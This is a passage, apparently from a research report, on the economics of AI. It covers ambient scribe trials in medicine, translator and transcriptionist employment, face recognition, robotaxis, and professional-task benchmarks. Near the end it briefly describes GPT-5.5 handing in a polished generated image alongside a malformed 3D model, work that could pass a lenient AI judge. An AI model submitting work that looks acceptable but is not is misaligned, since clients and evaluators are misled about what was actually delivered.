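NEJM AI also published a trial of Abridge's AI scribe at the University of Wisconsin's health system, which Afshar and Baumann (2026) presented in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. The 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to start using the scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. Work outside office hours also appeared to fall by about half an hour, but after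 the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction was 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) studied far more people but did not randomise them. It compared 1,809 clinicians who got an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. Those with a scribe spent 16 minutes less (about 10%) on documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments. Their total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes, so they seem to have spent some of the saved time on other tasks in the system, such as answering patients' messages. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

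Two other studies found larger savings. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians used an AI scribe in simulated consultations. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compared real emergency visits with and without an AI scribe.

| Setting | What researchers compared | Change in documentation time |
|---|---|---|
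| Simulated consultations | Consultations with and without a scribe | −69% |
| Emergency department | Visits with and without a scribe | −28% |
| Five health systems | Clinicians with and without access | −10% |
| UCLA, Nabla | Doctors randomly given access or not | −9.5% |
| UCLA, DAX | Doctors randomly given access or not | −1.7% (not significant) |

The savings are largest in the studies that counted only consultations where doctors used the scribe. The lower figures include visits where doctors had a scribe but didn't use it, so they are a better guide to what a hospital gets for its money. The emergency figure may also overstate the savings if doctors used the scribe for patients whose notes were easy to write.

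Human scribes save time on a similar scale. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a scribe programme in two emergency departments that cut doctors' documentation time by 36%.

### Less burnout than the minutes explain

The effect on burnout looks bigger than the effect on time. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), the Wisconsin trial found a 20% reduction in burnout, but only a trend towards improvement in professional fulfilment. At UCLA, stress and exhaustion scores improved with both scribes, including DAX, which saved almost no time. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the JAMA study, told Mass General Brigham that the modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout.

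Doctors may find it less tiring to correct a note than to compose one while listening to a patient. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians said they had a lower mental load and paid more attention to patients. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would think about leaving, if they lost the software. But doctors in a trial know whether they have a scribe, and those who volunteered because they hoped for relief may be inclined to report it. The researchers also interviewed only ten clinicians.

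Users can misjudge how much time an AI scribe saves. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors reported saving hours a week, but computer logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over one hour in a five-day week. The logged figure covered only heavy users, so the average doctor in the survey probably saved less. The pilot found no significant change in burnout.

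Studies without a comparison group can't show how much of a change is due to the tool. One example is *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, in which the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis of 23 scribe studies, most of them rated low quality, that found a moderate reduction in workload.

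### Mistakes in the notes

At UCLA, doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies appeared "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. The Wisconsin team scored nearly 8,000 notes, and accuracy averaged 4.4 out of 5. The lowest average, 4.0, was for drawing information together.

A direct comparison with clinicians was much less favourable to AI scribes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a test by the US Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged consultations, and raters scored the notes without knowing who or what wrote them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. In the worst case, a patient with back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

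However, the raters judged raw drafts, which a doctor is supposed to correct before signing. The clinicians in the test also had a recording and no other task, unlike a doctor with another patient waiting. In ordinary practice at Wisconsin, professional coders found that notes made with AI supported the billed diagnosis better than notes written by people, scoring an average of 6.9 out of 10 compared with 5.9. The two results don't contradict each other, because supporting a bill is a narrower task than helping the next doctor.

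### Transcription or writing

An AI scribe uses speech recognition to transcribe the consultation and a language model to write the note. No trial has measured their contributions separately, but most of the recent gain probably comes from the language model, because doctors have had dictation software for many years. At Wisconsin, 39 of the 66 clinicians used a dictation product called Fluency Direct before the trial, so any benefit they got from the AI scribe was in addition to that of automatic transcription.

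Dictation saves typing, but the doctor still has to compose the note. Somebody would have to cut down even a word-perfect transcript of a consultation. In Medical Economics (2026), the physician Robert Wachter gives the example of a patient who mentions chest pain, digresses about a grandchild's soccer game and then mentions shortness of breath. The scribe has to put the two symptoms together and leave out the soccer game.

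Better speech recognition still helped, because the software had to transcribe two people in conversation rather than one person dictating. Some of the staged consultations in the Veterans test had accents, background noise or masks, according to NEJM Clinician. But the AI notes were also worse than human notes when the audio was clear, which a low word error rate would not have predicted, so mishearing can't be the only problem.

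A trial could separate the effects of transcription and writing by giving some doctors only a transcript and others a finished draft. Researchers can also test the writing alone. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) gave eye doctors in Freiburg a language model that drafted the conclusions of discharge letters from the patient's records, without audio.

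### From one person's time to a whole organisation

These experiments tested software that is now old. Merali's largest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and the UCLA trial ended in January 2025. If task time fell by 8% a year for translators, as Merali found for consultants, analysts and managers, two more years of progress would cut the time per text by another 15%. Better models may not help as much with scribes, because a doctor still has to read the note.

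The participants were not typical either. Merali's translators had agreed to let a researcher monitor their use of AI, and the Wisconsin clinicians had to be willing to try the scribe. At four of the five health systems in the JAMA study, clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe. Even among these volunteers, only about 32% were recorded as using it in at least half of their visits, or 43% excluding the quarter whose usage was unknown. Staff whose employer orders them to use a scribe might use it less, or check its notes less carefully.

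A two-month trial is too short to show how a tool's benefits will change with use, so it may understate or overstate them. Doctors may get faster with practice. They may also come to trust the drafts and stop noticing invented sentences, which would save time but leave more errors in the record.

A bigger difficulty is that a gain for one person may disappear when everyone has the tool. Merali's translators earned 16% more per minute with a tenfold larger model because they were paid a fixed price for each text. In the market, clients can offer less once they know that all translators have become faster. The eBay study is stronger here because it measured total exports rather than the sales of a few sellers, but some of those exports may have replaced purchases from shops in Latin America.

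In a hospital, the saved time may be too scattered to use. Sixteen minutes is about 3% of an eight-hour day, saved a minute or so at a time between patients. Rotenstein and colleagues found 1.7% more visits, worth about $167 a month in revenue per clinician before the cost of the software. No health system in the study required its clinicians to book more patients. A clinic that did could see more people, but its clinicians' burnout might improve less.

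### Why quality and usefulness came apart

On eBay, a seven-point gain in accepted translations changed buyers' behaviour at once. Buyers used the output directly, nobody had to check it, and they could shop as before. Brynjolfsson told MIT News that the company needed few other changes to benefit, but warned that this is not true of most uses of machine learning.

AI scribes turn a rambling conversation into a structured medical note, which is a much larger technical advance than replacing "cellular" with "cell phones". Yet doctors who got the software saved only about a tenth of their documentation time, and sometimes less. They had to check each draft, they often didn't use the scribe, and writing notes was only part of their day.

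The same scribe software can have a much larger effect when it replaces a human scribe rather than a doctor's own typing. After the trial, Wisconsin extended the software to 556 clinicians. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of clinicians using human scribes who listened in remotely fell from 250 to 35, and the cost of this service fell by $4.4 million.

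## Employment and workload figures for the four applications

The fall in the use of human scribes at Wisconsin's health system is easier to interpret than most figures on AI and jobs. The United States had more interpreters and translators in 2025 than in 2016, although software now translates far more words than people do. Medical transcription lost much of its workforce before today's AI scribes existed. Robotaxis do a taxi driver's whole task, but they make so few trips that their effect barely shows in national job counts.

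### What a job count combines

The number of people working in an occupation depends on how much paid work there is, how much of it still involves a person, and how much each person gets through:

$$L = \frac{V \times s}{p}$$

Here *L* is the number of workers, *V* the volume of paid work, *s* the share of that work involving a person, and *p* the volume each worker handles in a year. Suppose demand for translation doubles, software takes over 30% of it completely, and post-editing makes the remaining translators 40% faster. Employment is unchanged, since 2 × 0.7 / 1.4 = 1, so AI's effect would not be visible from the job count alone.

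Trade also changes the employment count. If an agency in Chicago starts sending manuals to a translator in Buenos Aires, the US loses work even if AI played no part. A hospital that admits more Spanish-speaking patients needs more interpreters, however good the software is. When rates fall, pay drops before employment does, if people can afford to stay.

### Official counts of translators

The US had 68,200 jobs for interpreters and translators in 2016, and official statisticians expected 80,300 by 2026, according to Slator's *US predicts strong job growth*. Slator gives the official count for 2023 as about 78,300. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* puts the number at 73,900 in 2025, 6% lower than in 2023, and projects only 75,400 by 2035.

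Nearly all of the recent drop seems to have been among the self-employed, who held 32% of the jobs in 2023 (about 25,100) and 28% in 2025 (about 20,700). The number of employees stayed close to 53,200. These are estimates from rounded percentages, and the Bureau's counts for different years aren't perfectly comparable. But it makes sense that freelancers would lose work first, because a client can stop sending them texts without dismissing anybody.

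The count also combines interpreters and translators, whose prospects differ. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects video relay services, which let deaf people make calls through an interpreter, to increase demand for sign language interpreters. That growth could hide a larger loss among people who translate documents. The Bureau says many translation jobs will survive because computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. That claim already looks out of date for written text in major languages, given how often machines beat agency translators in WMT's 2025 competition.

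Interpreters' and translators' pay has fallen relative to that of other workers. The median interpreter or translator earned 25% more than the median American worker in 2016 and 18% more in 2025 ($60,170 against $50,980). The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy. The newspaper may have compared them with mean pay, which high earners pull up. Neither comparison includes freelancers' incomes.

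### The jobs that never appeared

A national count can't show how many translators there would have been without machine translation. Llanos-Paredes and Frey tried to estimate this in a 2025 study by comparing 695 local labour markets in the US after 2010, when Google Translate became available as a phone app. Translator employment did worse in markets where interest in Google Translate was greater.

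That pattern alone could be misleading. For example, a city with many new immigrants may have more searches for Google Translate and also need more interpreters. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use the app and can affect translators' jobs only through that use. They also ran placebo tests, checking for the same pattern in places where machine translation could not have produced it.

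Frey estimates that machine translation had left about 28,000 fewer translator jobs by 2023 than there would otherwise have been. Most of these are jobs that employers never created, not jobs they cut. If the study and the official statistics count roughly the same people, there would have been about 106,000 jobs in 2023 without machine translation instead of 78,300, so it had made the occupation about a quarter smaller. This happened before language models could have had much effect.

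In *Is Google Translate replacing translators*, wxrks, which sells translation technology, objects that ordinary people search for Google Translate to read web pages, while large buyers of translation use long-term contracts. So searches are a poor measure of what those buyers do. But a poor measure would normally weaken an apparent relationship with employment rather than create one, unless its errors were related to local demand for translators.

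Extrapolating from local differences to a national total seems weaker. Translators can work from anywhere, so when a firm in Denver stops buying translations, the person who loses the work may live in Ohio. A comparison of areas would miss that loss, or even count Ohio's decline as unrelated to machine translation. The 28,000 figure is best read as a rough estimate of a real effect.

The study also found that demand for language skills fell in other jobs. In areas with heavy use of machine translation, employers advertised fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, though the decline was smaller in IT and engineering. An older OECD study, *Not lost in translation*, tracked vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. It is useful mainly as a baseline from before ChatGPT, and vacancies are a poor measure of demand for freelancers, whom clients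 hire text by text.

### Freelance work and the price of a word

Online marketplaces record each job, so changes appear there sooner. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study that compared language pairs before and after Google Translate covered them. Transactions for routine translation fell by 13–20%. *AI and Jobs* (2023) found that translators on a freelance platform took on 9% fewer jobs after ChatGPT launched, using people in construction design as the comparison group.

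The Financial Times cites a much larger fall of almost 50% in new translation projects on the main marketplaces over the two years after ChatGPT's launch. This figure covers a longer period, but it has no comparison group, and some clients may have moved to other ways of hiring.

Translators who still have work increasingly do post-editing at lower rates. A Czech subtitle translator told the Financial Times that one agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal and financial texts said agencies in her field had cut their per-word rates by about half.

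In Merali's experiment, translators with a language model took 31% less time, so they could do about 1.45 times as much in an hour. At that speed, halving the rate would lower hourly earnings by about 28%, and the subtitle agency's cut would lower them by 57%. A translator in Taiwan thought careful post-editing was harder than translating, because he had to compare the original with the machine's version. These are individual cases, and translators with bad news may have been more willing to talk, but a tool that makes people more productive can still lower their hourly earnings if rates fall far enough.

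Experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse this work and that less skilled people are taking it. Some companies have begun to publish machine translations without post-editing, which would be full replacement and would not appear in any survey of post-editors.

ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* found that both companies and freelancers use machine translation in more than half of their professional translation work, and that almost one freelancer in four was considering giving up freelancing. Bowker and Rodrigues's *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026) found that 29% of respondents were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, and another 18% were undecided. Most respondents reported a shift from translating towards post-editing.

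Only 175 of about 2,750 members of Quebec's translators' association completed the survey. People upset about AI may have been more willing to spend 45 minutes answering questions about it, and people who had already left the association weren't invited. Bowker and Rodrigues also cite a British survey in which post-editing made up 23.5% of translators' work on average. This is consistent with the European figure, because translators can choose to use a machine's draft without selling the job as post-editing.

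### How most words can go to machines while translators remain

Google reported in April 2026 that people translate about a trillion words a month with its products. As a rule of thumb, a professional translates 2,500 words a day, or about 50,000 a month, so the same volume would take 20 million full-time translators. Most of those words are presumably everyday reading and messages that nobody would have hired a translator for.

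Figures from Canada's federal government make it possible, unusually, to put a limit on how much human work machine translation replaces. The government's Translation Bureau employs translators and also runs GCtranslate, an AI tool for public servants that opened in June 2025. The Bureau translated 371 million words in 2023–24, according to the Government of Canada's *The Translation Bureau*. Professionals translated about 253 million words in 2025–26, and GCtranslate translated about 380 million up to the end of June 2026, according to the Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. GCtranslate therefore did about 60% of the total, though its figure covers a slightly longer period.

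Professionals translated 118 million fewer words than two years earlier. Even if GCtranslate caused that entire drop, the drop would account for less than a third of the words it translated. The rest was either new work or work that had already left the Bureau. GCtranslate also seems to serve different needs, since about 30% of its translations go from French to English, compared with 7% of those that professionals do for departments. Perhaps English-speaking staff use it to read things they would never have sent to a translator.

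Some of the drop may have nothing to do with AI. Hours of interpreting fell by about a fifth over the same two years, from 47,000 to 37,800, even though GCtranslate doesn't interpret. An election also slowed parliamentary work in 2025. On the other hand, public servants were using machine translation long before GCtranslate. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* reports that departments' demand for the Bureau's services fell by 17% in 2023–24 while the amount of content was rising, and that the Bureau blamed free internet tools. Some of the text that GCtranslate now handles had probably already moved from human translators to free websites.

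The number of translators at the Translation Bureau has fallen more slowly than the number of words it translates. The Bureau had 683 translators in March 2026, down 6% from the 730 reported in its *Data and facts for fiscal year 2024–2025*. The Logic found that staff workloads were growing because the Bureau was sending less work to freelancers. CFJC Today's *Federal union concerned about planned cuts to Translation Bureau* (2025) describes a plan to cut 339 positions, almost a quarter of the workforce, over five years by not replacing people who leave.

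Chinese figures show the same combination of heavy automation and steady employment. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports on a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing. Citing an industry report, Peng said that companies deliver almost 30% of translation tasks with no human involvement and about 40% through post-editing. Yet China had 6.87 million people working in translation, 0.9% more than a year before. This count must use a far broader definition of translation work than the American one. The industry's output shrank in 2025, but the statistics leave out technology firms that sell AI translation, so some of the business may have just moved to those firms.

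Peng said that no reputable publisher would print a machine translation directly. In Canada the obstacle is partly legal. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) reminds employees that they remain responsible for complying with the Official Languages Act when they use the tool, and tells them to review its output carefully. More accurate software would make that review quicker, but a person would still be responsible for the text.

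### Typists, court reporters and captioners

Medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recorded dictation, have lost a larger share of their jobs than translators have. Official counts fell from about 95,000 in 2010 to fewer than 60,000 in 2016, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has projected further decline since.

Speech recognition was only one cause of the loss of transcription jobs. Hospitals also sent dictation to cheaper typists abroad, and electronic records led many doctors, who are paid much more than typists, to type or click through their notes themselves. AI scribes now do some of this work for doctors. Anyone who measured AI's effect by counting transcriptionists would miss this saving and would attribute to AI job losses caused by offshoring and electronic records.

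Court reporters, who produce a word-for-word record of trials and depositions, hold roughly 20,000 jobs in the US if live captioners are included. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives their median pay in 2025 as $72,420, 42% above the median for all workers. This is evidence that software has not made them unnecessary, though pay can also rise in a shrinking occupation if older reporters retire faster than new ones qualify.

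Laws protect some court reporters' jobs. US federal courts may record proceedings electronically and have the recording transcribed, but California law forbids electronic recording in many kinds of case. In 2024 the Los Angeles court ordered exceptions for some hearings because it couldn't find enough reporters. Word error rate also doesn't measure some of a reporter's work, such as stopping two lawyers who are talking at once and certifying the transcript. The parties need that certification if an appeal depends on whether a witness said "can" or "can't".

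Captioning is now split between software and people, much as translation is. YouTube introduced automatic captions in 2009, and software now captions enormous amounts of video that nobody would have paid a person to caption. People still caption live broadcasts and official proceedings, where errors are public and there may be a legal duty to serve deaf viewers. Some captioners keep up by repeating what they hear into a speech recogniser trained on their own voice.

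### New work in face recognition

The Met's cameras compared more than three million faces with a watchlist in the year to September 2025. If the list held 15,000 people, the low end of the range for 2026, the system made about 47 billion comparisons. One officer making a comparison every second would need about 1,500 years to do the same. No police force ever employed people to do this, so the cameras have replaced almost nobody. They have created work, because officers have to staff the van, check the alerts and deal with the people they arrest.

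Searches after a crime also need human examiners. In the year to March 2026, about 216,000 such searches by British police returned a possible match. If checking the results takes 20 minutes per search, which is only a guess, the work takes about 72,000 hours a year, or the time of about 42 full-time staff. The software has saved labour on some serious cases, where a detective might have spent days looking through albums of photographs, and added it on some minor ones, where the detective might not have bothered.

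Passport gates come closest to replacing workers. An officer used to compare every traveller with a photograph. Now one officer can watch a row of gates and deal with the people they reject. Banks that open accounts from a selfie and a picture of a passport have also removed a routine check by branch staff, although people may still review doubtful cases.

Automated face comparison does not necessarily reduce the number of staff border agencies need. Passenger numbers, security policy and budgets all affect hiring, and officers also question people and search luggage. New systems can also slow border checks. In October 2025 the EU began recording face images and fingerprints of most visitors from outside the bloc instead of stamping their passports. Registering a visitor for the first time takes longer than stamping a passport, and airports complained of longer queues.

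### Robotaxis and paid drivers

A robotaxi ride replaces a driver's task more completely than most machine translation replaces a translator's, because the passenger would often have paid a person for the same trip. The data firm YipitData estimated that Waymo had about 27% of ride-hailing spending in its San Francisco service area in the spring of 2025, more than Lyft. This figure overstates Waymo's share of rides, because it charged more than its rivals at the time. It also excludes trips beyond the service area, including most airport trips in that period.

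Waymo would account for about one in every 14,000 miles driven in the United States if its other cars drove as much as those in California. On that assumption, its fleet covered about 60 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, while Americans drive roughly 820 billion miles a quarter. Most American driving is unpaid and in private cars. Job counts exclude it, and it would continue even if robotaxis replaced every taxi driver in the country.

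Few drivers' jobs are at stake so far, too. Waymo gives at most about 640,000 rides a week. If we also assume that a human driver completes two rides an hour, those rides would occupy 8,000 full-time drivers. The loss to drivers is probably smaller, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or driven themselves.

That loss needn't appear as unemployment, because ride-hailing companies pay by the trip and people can drive as much or as little as they like. If robotaxis took 20% of a city's rides and the total didn't grow, drivers would earn 20% less on average if they all carried on, or as much as before if a fifth of them quit. Hourly earnings are therefore a better early sign than the number of drivers, but they also depend on petrol prices, the apps' commissions and the number of new drivers. Taxi drivers in Wuhan, where Baidu's Apollo Go had hundreds of cars, were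 already complaining in 2024 that its cheap rides were taking their customers.

Robotaxis also create jobs. Waymo had 70 remote assistants on duty around the clock in early 2026, which takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week. Depots need people to clean, charge and repair the cars, and Waymo leaves much of this work to contractors such as Avis in Dallas. It has also paid gig workers to close doors that passengers left open, since the car can't drive off with a door open. All these workers are probably far fewer than the drivers needed to provide the same rides, because otherwise the cars would save little labour. The jobs won't necessarily go to drivers, and a depot can't offer the flexible hours that attract many of them to ride-hailing.

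### Driverless lorries

The US has about 2.2 million heavy-lorry drivers, so automating freight would affect employment much more than automating taxis. Aurora's driverless runs in Texas were far too few to affect that number, and the company later put an observer back in the cab, whose wages the customer still has to cover.

Driverless trucks are most established in highly restricted settings such as mines. Rio Tinto has used them at its iron ore mines in Western Australia since 2008, with staff in Perth supervising from well over a thousand kilometres away. A mine has few pedestrians and a single owner who can design the roads around the trucks. The owner also has to fly drivers in and house them, which makes each driver expensive to employ. Driving on a public motorway is technically harder to automate, and replacing a driver there saves less money.

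Rules written for human drivers also make it harder to run driverless lorries. A lorry driver who breaks down on an American highway has to put warning triangles on the road, and a driverless lorry has nobody on board to do this. The regulator refused to exempt Aurora and Waymo in 2024, then allowed flashing lights on the cab instead under a temporary waiver in 2025. Drivers also secure loads, inspect brakes and handle paperwork at warehouses. If driverless lorries cover only the highway part of a journey, companies may cut long-distance jobs but hire more local drivers for each end.

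### How much human work each application has replaced

The shares and job effects in this table are estimates unless they come from an official count. AI is only one of several causes of the changes in jobs.

| | Translation | Speech recognition | Face recognition | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with no person | Everyday reading and messages; almost 30% of Chinese firms' translation tasks | Dictation; captions for most online video | Most checks at passport gates; scanning crowds | Robotaxi rides; haulage in some mines |
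| Share of volume | Most words worldwide; about 60% in Canada's federal government | Probably most hours of captioned video; little of the official court record | Nearly all comparisons of faces | About 27% of ride-hailing spending in Waymo's San Francisco area in 2025; under 0.01% of US driving |
| Change in jobs | US jobs down 6% from 2023 to 2025, after years of growth | US medical transcriptionists down about 40% from 2010 to 2016 | No clear loss; some new work for police | Work equal to at most 8,000 full-time US drivers |
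| What people still do | Post-editing, interpreting, contracts, publishing | Court records, live captions, correcting medical notes | Checking matches, questioning travellers, making arrests | Nearly all driving; remote help, cleaning and repairs |
| What holds back the rest | Liability, language laws, weaker results in speech and small languages | Court rules, invented or misheard words, need for certification | Law, public opposition, poor images | Permits, weather, cost, proof of safety |

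## Usage, revenue and paid-project tests compared with benchmark scores

Language models do work as varied as drafting contracts and debugging websites, so analysts have no single unit for counting it, as they do for translation (words) and taxi service (rides). To judge how far AI as a whole has spread, they use cruder figures, such as the share of firms that use it, the number of users, developers' revenue, and samples of what people ask the models to do. Most of the current data are about language models. Adoption and revenue have risen steeply, and so have benchmark scores, but there is little evidence that either predicts the other.

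### Surveys of firms and counts of users

Surveys differ widely on how many businesses use AI. The US Census Bureau, using its broader question, put the figure at about 17%. In November 2025 the consultancy McKinsey reported in *The State of AI in 2025* that 88% of its respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The Census figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size, whereas more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in yearly revenue.

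Both figures can rise without any progress in AI, for example when a supplier adds an assistant to an office package that firms already buy. They can also stay flat while AI improves. A firm that asked a chatbot for slogans in 2024 and hands it whole advertising campaigns in 2026 answers yes in both years to a survey question about whether it uses AI.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with over 800 million for ChatGPT a year earlier. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million. A given total is easier to reach with a monthly count than a weekly one, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once in a month.

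Many users also ask for things that older models could already do, such as recipes, so a model that gets better at proving theorems won't change how often they ask. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that over 70% of consumers' messages were unrelated to work by mid-2025.

Records of tasks are more informative, but they depend on which customers a researcher looks at. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2025 that businesses connecting their own software to Claude delegated the task in 77% of cases, with little back-and-forth. Users of the Claude app did so about half the time. If Anthropic signs up more businesses, the overall share of delegated tasks will rise even if no model improves.

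The most useful figure might be how much of a task people hand over to AI. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports from Epoch's own polling that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task. A move to whole tasks would be a sign of greater disruption to jobs, but a count of users would not show it.

### What revenue adds

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's account of a securities filing. The company's operating loss was $567 million, or about 3% of revenue, so customers paid for nearly all of its operating costs, and subsidy explains little of the revenue. Those costs included nearly $10 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

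Revenue does not follow capability closely. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while its models were still improving quickly. Revenue also depends on prices, rivals and the supply of chips.

The model with the best scores may also be too slow or expensive for most purposes. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On average, it took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, and it took more than four minutes to begin answering. That may be fine for searching legal documents overnight, but it is too slow for a shop to use in customer chats.

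### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

Some researchers have tried to build tests that fall between benchmarks and deployment, using tasks from paid work and human judges. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet, following World Health Organization standards.

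Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie. The usual score is the share of tasks on which the AI wins or ties. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47%, as CoinGeek reported. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%, so the experts still preferred the professional's work in about a quarter of cases.

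Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares the work of different models. In June, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 1932 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The comparison includes no human work, so the scores only rank models against each other.

The choice of occupations is also open to dispute. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and that many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers areas such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. This selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but results from it would be a poor estimate of AI's effects on the whole economy.

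### How the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected work that freelancers had mostly already done for clients. They recruited 358 people through Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each old project. They checked 550 of these, added some from elsewhere and kept 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One, which took the freelancer 60 hours, asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five short animations.

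An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a series of steps with software tools, gets the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a majority judge that its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
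| Tasks | 1,320, written for the test | 240, mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, emails | Designs, videos, 3D models, music |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six projects worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value of about $144,000. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

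Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but evaluators who reject nearly everything will usually agree by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement matters much more now that agents produce work that a client might accept.

The score has since risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

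Part of this rise comes from giving the agents more time and better tools. In the first tests they had an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics chip when needed, and a second AI that criticised each draft. These changes alone probably did little to raise scores, since Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the researchers extended the time limit and installed more software.

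In July the Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project, while the median freelancer in the original collection had charged $200. If every attempt used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950 at a 15.8% success rate, more than the average human price of about $600. At a 41.3% success rate, it would have cost about $360. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, but checking which ones succeeded adds to the cost.

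AI can't yet take over that checking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched people's. It was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people had passed 6.3%, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, the client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice the problem.

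### Clients, changed instructions and liability

In both tests, the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. A real client may look at a first draft of a logo and decide it should be friendlier, or change the budget halfway through. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that depends on dealing with a client, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management. It also leaves out jobs whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results.

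GDPval's files are also unusually tidy. The test supplies everything the AI needs except what it can find on the web, whereas an office worker has to find the right version of a spreadsheet among several old ones. Brand and Burnham describe a third test, APEX-Agents, that deliberately adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law and take people about two hours each. The best model in February scored 30%, far below the best GDPval score, although the tests also differ in other ways.

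Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index measures who bears the consequences of a mistake. If an account manager sends a customer an AI-written quote that leaves out a required safety standard, the manufacturer may lose the contract or face a claim. An expert comparing that quote with another can mark it down for the omission, but this lowers the AI's score by the same amount as any other lost comparison.

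Some of these omissions make AI look less useful than it is. The Remote Labor Index counts a nearly finished animation as a failure, even if a client could send it back with two comments and get an acceptable one an hour later.

### Why near-parity on GDPval came with muted economic effects

A simple calculation shows how much time such scores ought to save. Suppose a firm tries the AI first, spends *r* hours checking the result, and has a person do the work from scratch in *H* hours if the AI has failed. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the expected human time is

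$$T = r + (1-p)H$$

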